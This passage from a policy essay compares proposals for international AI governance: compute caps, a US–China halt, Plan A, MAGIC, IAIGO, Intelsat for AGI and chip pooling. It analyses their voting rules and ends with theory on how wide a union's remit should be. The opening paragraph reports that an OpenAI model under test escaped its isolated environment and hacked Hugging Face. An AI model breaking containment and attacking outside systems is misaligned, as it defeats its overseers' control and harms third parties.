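The last of these gaps is the most serious for a body concerned with catastrophe. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, describes how an OpenAI model under test broke out of its isolated environment that month and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A register of public APIs would not have prevented this incident.

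Bayer expects the organisation to grow, and suggests later branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. It might grow sooner than she intends, because she would build on AI companies' existing terms of use, which prohibit military, surveillance and disinformation uses. She excludes privacy because governments disagree about it, but they disagree at least as much about surveillance and disinformation.

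### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 centered on a global compute cap. Countries would hold separate negotiations over an international agency to enforce the cap. The draft also committed its members to avoid an arms race and covered emergency plans, communication between governments and protection for whistleblowers.

A cap goes further than certification or licensing, which let a developer go ahead once it has satisfied a regulator. No developer, however careful, may exceed a cap, but states would keep almost complete freedom below it.

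Whether such a treaty stayed narrow would depend on who could change its cap. If the cap fell along with training costs, it would apply to more and more ordinary developers.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is a much more detailed attempt to make a cap hold. They first consider which countries have to take part. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

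They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that every other country eventually joins. They expect most governments to do so once they understand the danger, and would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. Governments that still refuse could face economic sanctions.

The United States and China would also be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Other countries with significant power over AI development could join the council later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. But while it has only two members, a majority requires both, so either country could block a change. The separate draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives other members more say through its conference of all parties.

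#### The training limits

The agreement sorts training runs by the total number of operations they use:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they need no permission.

These limits are low enough to prohibit anyone from training DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B or GPT-4 again. Scher and colleagues estimate that the first two took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, and Belfield gives 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny is a hundred times higher than this agreement's threshold for banning training.

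Scher and colleagues defend the low limits by saying that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and that setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low. They also want training to stop well before the danger point, because once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control every use of it as well as training.

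#### Chips

To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. It would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers developed reliable controls built into the chips.

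Scher and colleagues reject tracking only newly made chips, even though this would be politically easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if these are a small share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because each of the two leading countries would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

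#### Research

Because training keeps getting more efficient, a compute cap would not be enough for long. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. Efficiency can also jump suddenly. By another estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

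The coalition could keep lowering the cap, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable. They instead propose banning research that advances towards ASI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. Developers of permitted medium-sized models could use only approved methods.

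They think a research ban is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, set up whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence. The agreement goes further than the 1946 plan because it would let nobody do the banned research, while the ADA would have carried out dangerous atomic research itself.

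#### Outsiders, and countries that leave

Under the first article, members must help with reasonable measures to stop outsiders from developing ASI, or at least not obstruct them. Only members may own or operate chips that could lead to ASI without supervision. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and countries could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, partly to minimize such action.

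However much notice a country gave before leaving, it would become an outsider, and the remaining members would already have agreed to deny outsiders chips and stop them from building ASI. A legal right to leave would therefore be of little use to a country that wanted to restart its own frontier programme.

#### Whether the remit would stay narrow

The agreement would let states regulate privacy, copyright and employment as they liked, and decide how people use existing models. But to prevent ASI, its single purpose, it would send foreign inspectors into data centres and make some computer science research illegal. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and the research ban might later extend to other approaches to AI.

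The conditions for ending the halt could widen the remit further. The main ones concern safety, such as a long record of success in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. But Scher and colleagues say governments may also want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before ending the halt. If so, an agreement made to prevent extinction would stay in force until its members agreed that they had solved these economic and political problems too.

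Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument against doing nothing, but it is less useful for choosing between their agreement and a weaker one, which might reduce the same danger with less surveillance.

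### Plan A: two rivals and hardly any central body

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends strict limits on AI development with almost no international authority to impose them. It is a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal called Plan A. According to *Introducing Plan A* by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to *AI 2040*, the writers chose to have the American government make good decisions, but had other countries act as they think those countries really would.

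Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained its four principles to 80,000 Hours:

- Buy time. Countries prohibit the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. They raise the permitted level of capability together, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts.
- Make research fully transparent. Developers publish almost everything about how they train their models. The finished models stay secure, and customers' conversations are supposed to stay private.
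- Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach a similar level, so that nobody gains an overwhelming lead. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from slower progress and open research.
- Make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed after some years, the world would have far more computing power than before and the race would be faster. Governments therefore need a way to destroy the data centres built in the meantime.

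The last principle takes the place of an enforcement agency. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips to stop the United States from getting them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. Governments could also give each other kill switches.

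Each country would regulate its own companies while the others monitored what was happening there. Alexander describes the remaining countries as observers with almost no vote, who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. With so little central staff, the main shared expense would be monitoring equipment, which 80,000 Hours estimates at perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

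#### How an unsafe practice comes to an end

The United States and China would still have to make many decisions together. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement from the same group, lists some of them, including which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to allow and which research is worth its risks. The group hopes that publishing the research will lead to better decisions. The people who know most about a new system now usually work for the company that built it, so officials have to rely on advisers with a conflict of interest. Under Plan A, academics, rival companies and members of the public could examine the same evidence.

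Openness would also help anyone running a secret project. The group very roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside sealed data centres. It accepts the greater leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while it does its job. The technique could be very valuable, but developers test a model's safety before releasing it, and the tests would be much less informative if the model then acquired new abilities. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States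 adopts one too. More generally, countries ban a practice everywhere once most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

#### The objection that this is only bargaining by force

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half of a deal because it explains in detail how two governments could watch each other and destroy each other's data centres, but hardly explains how they would settle a disagreement before that point. The critic argues that an agreement should limit bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to produce different results from those the stronger side could impose. Plan A would instead give both governments better information and then let them use whatever force they have.

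The critic doubts that either country would put so much of its economy at risk on these terms, and sees no reason to expect wise decisions from countries whose votes are weighted by bargaining power. A better procedure would be hard to find, because rules that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would accept a better system if someone proposed one. The author said that even handling disputes case by case, with open research and the threat of destroying data centres, would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

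The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch. There is no equally clear signal that AI is escaping control, and experts would probably disagree about whether it was. Each government would therefore suspect that the other might destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage over America from a collapse that hurt both.

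The objection that Plan A is not a settled deal seems right, and the author's reply largely concedes it. This doesn't mean the plan would be worse than no agreement, since governments already bargain by force without one and usually know less about each other's research than they would under the plan.

Part of the objection also applies to Scher and colleagues' agreement. It has a dispute process, but its council would begin with the same two governments and no one to break a tie. If they could not agree, though, the 10^24 FLOP limit would remain in force, whereas in the Plan A example the Chinese company could apparently continue until Xi gave way. A written limit that still applies during a dispute is a considerable advantage if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

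The critic also questions whether China would want the deal. The scenario assumes China is falling behind and fears what the United States might do with its lead, but the critic thinks China may well keep up, or not see the danger. The author accepted that this would weaken China's reasons for joining, and added that it would give the United States more reason to want an agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

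#### How far Plan A would spread

Plan A starts with AI research, but in the scenario it comes to cover so much of the economy that it would be hard to call the resulting mandate minimal. The participating countries use tradable rights to computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, confine AI-driven growth to monitored special zones, and check how robots are used. There are reasons for each step. For example, if one country's economy grew much faster than the other's, it could soon overpower its rival, and the arms race would start again.

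Monitoring could widen the arrangement even without a new agreement. The critic says that if most work came to depend on AI, governments with access to the data centres could see most of what people do. The scenario limits unrecorded use to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, and the critic sees little to stop governments from abandoning even that protection. The author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. That would help, but the remaining users' privacy would still depend on both governments keeping a promise, and the rest of the deal could work even if they broke it.

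### The designs compared

| Design | Remit | Who has to comply | Who decides | Cost of refusing or leaving | What states keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards for civilian AI | Governments | The organisation certifies; members impose trade barriers | Lost exports and possibly chips | Military AI; regulation of their own companies |
| Belfield | Frontier AI, plus research and benefit-sharing | Governments, which regulate companies | The agency certifies countries; governments supervise training | No imports of advanced chips | Smaller systems; copyright, liability and competition |
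| Bayer | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Companies that provide or use registered APIs | States, companies, researchers and civil society; states can veto founding standards | Loss of registration, access and reputation | Privacy, bias and market regulation |
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above a compute cap | Governments and developers | Member states, with an agency still to negotiate | Depends on the later agency | Nearly everything below the cap |
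| Scher and colleagues | Preventing ASI, through limits on training, chips and research | Governments, developers and researchers | A council that starts with the United States and China | No unsupervised AI chips; sanctions; possible disruption of projects | Use of existing AI; training below 10^22 FLOP |
| AI Futures Project | The pace and openness of AI research, later also growth and robots | Governments, which regulate companies | Mainly the United States and China, by bargaining | Destruction of new data centres if the deal collapses | Regulation of their own companies, within the jointly agreed limits |

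## Drafted designs that pool wider powers among states

Some proposals would have governments build advanced AI together and restrict it elsewhere. This gives countries more reason to join, but members must agree on much more, including who runs the laboratory, how to stop the strongest member from taking it over, and who gets the results.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution with a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Training runs above a compute cap, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal everywhere else. Scher and colleagues later chose the same cap for a halt without such a laboratory. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before.

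MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, then the largest, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within limits. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. If they could not prove this, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs, so MAGIC might have halted the development of more capable systems for many years while its researchers looked for safe ones.

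Governments would enforce the cap by ordering cloud companies to refuse larger training runs, and would check each other's enforcement. They would also track chips, and would deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Members would jointly support MAGIC and share its results, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Hausenloy and colleagues did not propose a voting rule or address whether governments would agree to the plan.

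*Taking control* (Miotti 2025), written for Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, adds a lower "danger threshold". A company whose system fell between this threshold and the cap would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the system was safe. MAGIC would set the cap and revise it as algorithms improved. This gives it a conflict of interest, since lowering the cap would also extend its own monopoly. Member governments would probably want to set the cap themselves.

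A wide membership makes secrecy harder. The cap works better as more countries join, but each country that sends researchers could also send a spy. A leaked method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could do unusual damage, because it might also make the largest models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore let every country join the cap but admit only a vetted group to the research. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet, staff would know only their own part of the work, and anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison.

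The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. This is a poor example, because one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The proposal separates the cap from the research, which would reduce the risk of leaks, but most members would then have to trust a laboratory that their own experts could not enter.

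Miotti hoped that one major country would adopt a national cap, that governments would consider a treaty six months after the British summit, and that most major AI powers would sign within a year. None of this happened. MAGIC is now mainly of historical interest, though later designs keep its basic exchange: countries give up frontier training at home in return for a share in a common project.

### A United Nations organisation without vetoes

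*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes an organisation with a wider remit. It would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI, coordinate an international research programme, and oversee how countries use the results. It would also help poorer countries with technology and training, and support workers who lose their jobs. Christoph wrote the proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

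Leading companies could bring their existing projects into the common programme and still sell products. Large computing facilities would need licences, and the organisation would inspect them and track their hardware. Depending on the offence, a developer might have to correct its procedures or pay a fine, or might lose access to compute or face prosecution. Member states would provide money and technical resources and enforce the rules on their own territory.

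Christoph's technical definition would make this moratorium very broad, because the organisation would have to authorise many systems that nobody considers AGI. One of his thresholds for AGI is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of MAGIC's cap and less than a two-hundredth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

#### Who would have the votes

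A general assembly would set the organisation's direction and approve its budget. Countries with advanced AI would get 100 base votes each, plus more for their technological contributions. A middle group would get 50 each, plus more for population, and the remaining countries would get 25 each. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes.

The additional votes would matter more than the base votes. Suppose there were 10 leading AI countries in the top group, 50 countries in the middle and 130 at the bottom. On base votes alone, the bottom group would have 47% of the total and the top group only 14%. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept this, so they would bargain hard over how much their technology counted for.

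Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and procedural ones a simple majority. Christoph also says no member or coalition may exercise more than 40% of the voting power. He presumably meant formal blocs, because a cap on any group of members that votes the same way would prevent the assembly from passing anything. Countries could still coordinate informally, and a bloc with exactly 40% could stop every critical decision, because the remaining 60% would fall short of two-thirds.

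#### The veto at the last step

Leading AI countries would also sit on an executive council, alongside companies and rotating members from other regions. Christoph wants the council to decide by qualified majority so that no country can cause a deadlock. But he relies on the United Nations Security Council to act against states that break the rules, and there the United States and China would each still have the veto that Baruch tried to remove in 1946.

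Christoph's organisation would have its own penalties, such as cutting off compute. These might work against a company or a smaller country, but they would be much less useful against the United States or China, which could keep running the chips on their own territory. The organisation could still coordinate research and share benefits during a dispute between those two, but it could not force either one to stop.

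### A constituent assembly on the American model

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which Rufo Guerreschi convened in 2024, has worked more on how governments would write a treaty than on what the treaty would contain. In a project summary, the coalition proposes an organisation with three parts: an AI Safety Agency to set and enforce standards, an IT Security Agency for the computer systems that governments would rely on, and a Global Public Benefit AI Lab.

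The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, the programme that preceded the coalition, puts the cost of the laboratory at more than $15 billion. Governments and companies would own it jointly, and the *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* names the aircraft maker Airbus as one inspiration. According to *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, the laboratory would be funded by the initial investment and by income from licences, services and compliance certificates.

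#### How the assembly would work

Guerreschi takes as a model the way the American states replaced their confederation. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention, which wrote a new constitution in Philadelphia the following year. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to an amendment, but the new constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, so one state could no longer stop the others.

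Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, adapt this procedure to AI:

1. A small group of diverse countries, perhaps only seven, designs the process and promotes it.
2. Dozens of others join, and together they agree on a mandate for the assembly and on rules for electing its members and approving its work.
3. The assembly drafts a charter, whose mandate includes the joint laboratory.
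4. The charter becomes binding once 65% of the participating countries ratify it.

The United States and China could join at any stage, on equal terms or with somewhat more power than the others. Votes in the assembly would at first depend on population and economic output. If the two counted equally and every country took part, the United States would have roughly 15% of the votes and China 17% on recent figures. The Trustless Computing Association would give the first seven countries temporary economic and political advantages, because countries would otherwise find it safer to wait and see who else joined.

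The campaign presents its plan as an alternative to the usual diplomacy. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* criticises unstructured summits, unanimous declarations and vetoes. An assembly with a fixed mandate and a ratification rule would probably finish a text sooner than negotiators who must all agree on every clause.

#### The two countries that could stay out

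Finishing a text is only part of the problem, because a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The US Constitution needed nine states to ratify it and got the ninth in June 1788, but the union would have been very weak without Virginia and New York, which ratified over the following weeks. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and ratified after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it. An AI treaty would likewise be very weak without the United States and China, and other countries could not easily use trade to pressure them into joining.

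Guerreschi and Savio reply that the laboratory would be worth having anyway, since it would give its members their own AI and more leverage in trade talks. This may be true for countries that now depend on foreign companies. But $15 billion is small beside the $1 trillion that Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade if present trends continue. The laboratory might produce useful models without making others less likely to build dangerous ones.

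The coalition has since changed its strategy. Its organisers had planned to recruit between three and seven countries by the end of 2024 and at least 15 by November 2025. In an appeal for funds in early 2026, Guerreschi instead described a campaign to persuade President Trump to lead a treaty with Xi Jinping. He wrote that even 100 signatures would not matter without the United States and China. He said the coalition included ten NGOs and more than 40 advisers.

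The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI remains small, spending about $7,500 a month. After a discussion in Washington in September 2026, it started private consultations on what a treaty led by the United States and China should contain. It says it has working contacts with four of the twelve people it considers most able to influence Trump.

This approach is more realistic about power but gives up much of the original method. In January 2025, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* had warned against leaving the treaty to Washington and Beijing, because other countries would not obey strict rules they had no part in writing. An assembly could still work out the details after the two leaders agreed on the main points, but by then the leaders would probably have decided the questions that matter most to other countries.

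### Intelsat for AGI: a joint company with an American majority

"Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought and published in January 2026, starts with a design that the United States might accept. The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry depends on their companies.

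Other countries could join later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, and leaves China out because he assumes the United States would refuse.

The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its permission, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. They would also have to accept checks that any such model could not do much AI research by itself.

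MacAskill accepts that the extra money would bring AGI sooner, but thinks this is worth it if the project gets far enough ahead to slow down or pause at the most dangerous stages. The plan works only if the members are willing to pause after investing enormous sums, perhaps with China close behind. Hausenloy and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with an existing level of capability, but they ask much more of the companies that would have to stop.

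Members would fund the project by buying shares and would receive profits in proportion. Countries that stayed out but did no forbidden training would also get some of the profits, access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that trained above the limit without permission would lose all AI-related trade. A member could therefore leave without losing much if it only wanted to stop investing, but not if it wanted to restart its own frontier programme.

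#### Who can pass a decision, and who can block one

Votes would be allocated according to shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The organisation would sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members, including companies, but companies would get no votes.

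Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company to hire, how to constrain the AI's goals, when to deploy a model, how to enforce the rules, and whether to amend the treaty.

MacAskill's summary says that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision, but his draft treaty leaves this condition out. The table shows how much difference the condition makes, assuming that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders divide their 15% equally.

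| Coalition | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision under the draft treaty | Major decision if six founders must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Can pass | Can only block | Can only block |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | Can pass | Can only block | Can only block |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67% | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
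| United States and every non-founder | 85% | Can pass | Can pass | Can only block |
| Any four founders without the United States | 7.5% | Can do neither | Can do neither | Can only block |
| Every non-founder | 33% | Can do neither | Can do neither | Can do neither |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Can do neither | Can only block | Can only block |

The United States and the other founders would together pass the two-thirds mark by only a third of a percentage point, so if one of the eight refused, the rest would need votes from non-founders. The United States could block any decision alone, while the non-founders together would fall just short of a blocking share and would need one of the smaller founders to join them.

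Sales to companies would change these results, because companies' shares carry no votes and each remaining vote would count for more. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, only 78 points would carry votes, and the 52 held by the United States would be exactly two-thirds of them. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies bought only 12 points.

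The same problem could arise before anyone had bought the shares on sale, when the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points allocated, or 67.5%. The treaty could prevent this by counting unsold shares in the total.

With the founders' condition, the United States would always need five of its allies for a major decision, however many shares companies bought, and any four allies could block one. MacAskill's main check on American power therefore depends on a sentence that is missing from his treaty text. It would be easy to put back, but American negotiators would have good reason to leave it out.

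Even then, the United States would decide some important matters alone. A simple majority could apparently move the 10^27 FLOP limit or permit a training run outside the project, because neither is on the list of major decisions.

#### American dominance and the countries left out

MacAskill replies that the United States would probably dominate AI anyway. If the likely alternative is an American project with no foreign votes, allies gain from even a limited say. He also thinks allies have more leverage than they use today. They could withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips, sell them to China instead, or stop their citizens from working on American projects. The United States would get money, talented people and a more secure supply of chips in return for joining.

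This is a fair reply about the founding negotiations, but a weaker one about what happens after the project succeeds, because a government with AGI on its territory may no longer need its allies' machines. MacAskill therefore puts half of the data centres in other founding countries, gives all the founders access to shutdown switches, and would split the encrypted model among them so that six of the nine must agree to unlock it. He is unsure whether the encryption is technically feasible. The model also has to be unlocked before anyone can use it, so a government that seized a data centre while it was unlocked might still get a working copy.

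Another problem is that the founding group would exclude most of the world. MacAskill calls the group unrepresentative and unjust, but considers it perhaps the only feasible way to give several countries some control over AGI. He prefers a coalition of democracies partly because he expects its members to insist on checks on each other. Countries outside the group would have to rely on the promises made to those in good standing, and the founders alone could decide which countries qualified.

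China would be in an especially uncomfortable position. It could buy shares, but the United States would keep its majority however many China bought. China would have to accept this, go without frontier training, or lose access to AI trade and race against the project. The Soviet Union refused a comparable offer in 1946. MacAskill acknowledges that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China and so to avoid a race or conflict. He still tentatively prefers his own version because he thinks it is more feasible.

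### Pooling the chips themselves

Under the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, proposed in 2026, countries would hand most of their frontier compute to an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would first supervise existing data centres, then gradually move their work to a few secure sites. These sites would train and run models and host all research above a compute threshold, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved.

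As conditions became safer, countries would get back some of the computing power to run the common models for approved purposes. Quotas would take account of population and need, so that today's AI leaders did not keep their advantage forever. Members would also share the technologies that AI systems invented. The organisation would monitor every interaction between those systems and the outside world, which would involve it in ordinary economic life much more deeply than any of the other designs requires.

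The strategy models its decision-making on the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), which six countries created in the 1950s to govern two industries essential for war. The ECSC's executive, the High Authority, could make many decisions without asking each government. Ministers from the member states could restrain it on important matters, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. The new organisation would have a similar executive so that it could act quickly. The ECSC is also a useful example because it was set up quickly. France proposed it in May 1950, and it had working institutions in August 1952.

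The organisation could punish companies and governments by cutting off their access, first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Heavier penalties would need more votes. A country that left would lose the same access, and other members could disable any chips it kept.

An organisation with most of the world's advanced chips might become the tyrant it was meant to prevent. Under the strategy, the organisation's own use of AI would therefore be limited, and members would keep some powers outside it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing facilities. In extreme cases, a single country could attack a facility, which is one reason to build them far from cities.

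These powers would make it harder for anyone to capture the organisation, but they would also let a minority shut down machines that everyone already relied on. That minority could be smaller than the third of the votes that can block a new decision in MacAskill's design. A bloc might threaten a shutdown in a dispute over trade or territory. Raising the threshold would reduce that risk but make it easier for a large bloc to protect a dangerous project, and there may be no threshold that deals well with both problems.

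The plan for getting states to join is even more troubling. France, Britain and other European countries would form a coalition and press the United States and China to join. If those two countries developed AGI outside a common framework, the coalition could escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, conventional strikes on data centres. The strategy's author argues that threatened countries will eventually make such threats anyway and that early warnings are safer, but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. The ECSC is a weak precedent for this, because none of its six members joined under threat of attack from the others.

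### Federal, corporate or confederal?

Guerreschi calls his proposed organisation federal, but it is closer to a confederal arrangement. It would become a federation if members could not leave and its safety agency governed companies directly. His comparison with the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 suggests that he would welcome a move towards federation. Many governments would see such a move as a reason not to join.

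MacAskill's project is best understood as a joint company owned mainly by governments. Investors receive profits and influence in return for their money, and the majority owner decides everyday business. The founders' condition adds a confederal check, because it gives New Zealand and the United States equal weight.

The strategy for pooling chips is the most confederal of these designs, because states would hand over a particular resource and keep the means to take back control by force. Its executive would still have some federal powers over companies. MAGIC and Christoph's organisation look more like international agencies with a research programme. Both could bind companies through their member governments. The voting rules of Christoph's organisation would also make it supranational, at least until a dispute reached the Security Council.

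| Design | Remit | Who has to comply | Who decides | Cost of refusing or leaving | What states keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, with additions by Miotti | All training above a compute cap; sharing the results | Governments, which regulate cloud companies and developers | No voting rule; MAGIC sets the cap in Miotti's version | No advanced chips or chipmaking equipment; possible sanctions | Narrow AI and smaller training runs |
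| Christoph | Unauthorised AGI, joint research, deployment and benefit-sharing | Governments and developers | Assembly with weighted votes; council without vetoes | Loss of compute and benefits; possible Security Council action | Enforcement on their own territory; AI below the thresholds |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Safety standards, a joint laboratory and secure computer systems | Countries that ratify the charter, and their companies | Constituent assembly weighted by population and economic output; 65% must ratify | No share in the laboratory | Every power they can reliably exercise alone |
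| Forethought | Building AGI; permission for other training runs above 10^27 FLOP | Members; outsiders through trade | United States on ordinary matters; two-thirds of votes on major ones | No vote; no AI trade for those that train above the limit | Training below the limit |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Most frontier compute, and how people use it | Governments and companies | Executive on the ECSC model; a minority of states can stop the machines | Loss of models and compute; possible attack | Independent means to shut down the sites; later, compute for approved uses |

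## Theory: what joining costs, and where authority leads

A government deciding whether to join an AI authority has to weigh the danger it would escape against the freedom it would give up, and both depend on how wide the authority's remit is. Economists have modelled this choice for international unions in general. Their results mostly favour giving unions few powers, though there is a serious argument for giving them more.

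### The case for narrowness

Governments that disagree about privacy, free speech or workers' rights may still all want to avoid a disaster. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, compares an out-of-control AI system to an alien invasion, a threat that might persuade rivals to set their feuds aside. She would keep even human rights out of her proposed organisation's founding agreement, arguing that international bodies cooperate better when they don't discuss values. Her example is the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. She also expects governments to feel that they give up little by compromising, because the danger seems distant. But a government that considers the danger distant may also see little reason to let inspectors in.

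Each added power also gives some country a reason to stay out. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2001), in *The Political Economy of International Unions*, found in a formal model that a union with many side activities attracts few countries, while a union that sticks to a core attracts many. In the version they published in 2005, *International Unions*, a country's welfare is:

U = y − g + a × H(g + bG)

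Here y is the country's income, g is what it spends on a common good, and G is what the other members spend on it. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the share of the others' spending that benefits this country. H is the benefit from the good, which rises with spending but at a decreasing rate, and a is how much the country values that benefit. All members have to spend the same amount, which they choose by majority vote, so the result is the amount the median member prefers. A country gains from the others' spending but loses if the common amount is far from what it would have chosen alone, so the countries that join are those with preferences near the middle.

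Alesina and colleagues then compare two ways of running a union that could centralise several policies. If its agenda is open, the median member wants to centralise everything, because it will always like the result. Countries further from the middle foresee this and stay out. If the members first commit to a list of common policies, the union is at least as large as it would be with an open agenda, has no more common policies, and suits a majority of its members better.

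This is a good argument for writing down an AI authority's powers and making the list hard to extend, but it is less useful for working out who will join. The model treats all countries as the same size, whereas an AI authority needs two in particular, the United States and China. It also assumes that only members benefit. Alesina and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption would not change their results much, but it matters for catastrophic risk. If the United States and China stopped a dangerous training run, countries that had never signed anything would be safer too, so they would be tempted to stay out of even a very narrow body and still benefit from its protection.

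A narrow remit can still be too strict for some governments. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it demands of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement expected the US Senate to reject binding targets, so they let each country make its own pledge, which allowed the president to join without the Senate's approval. This weakened every country's obligations, and the United States still withdrew later.

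Large groups also take longer to reach agreement. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

### The case for breadth

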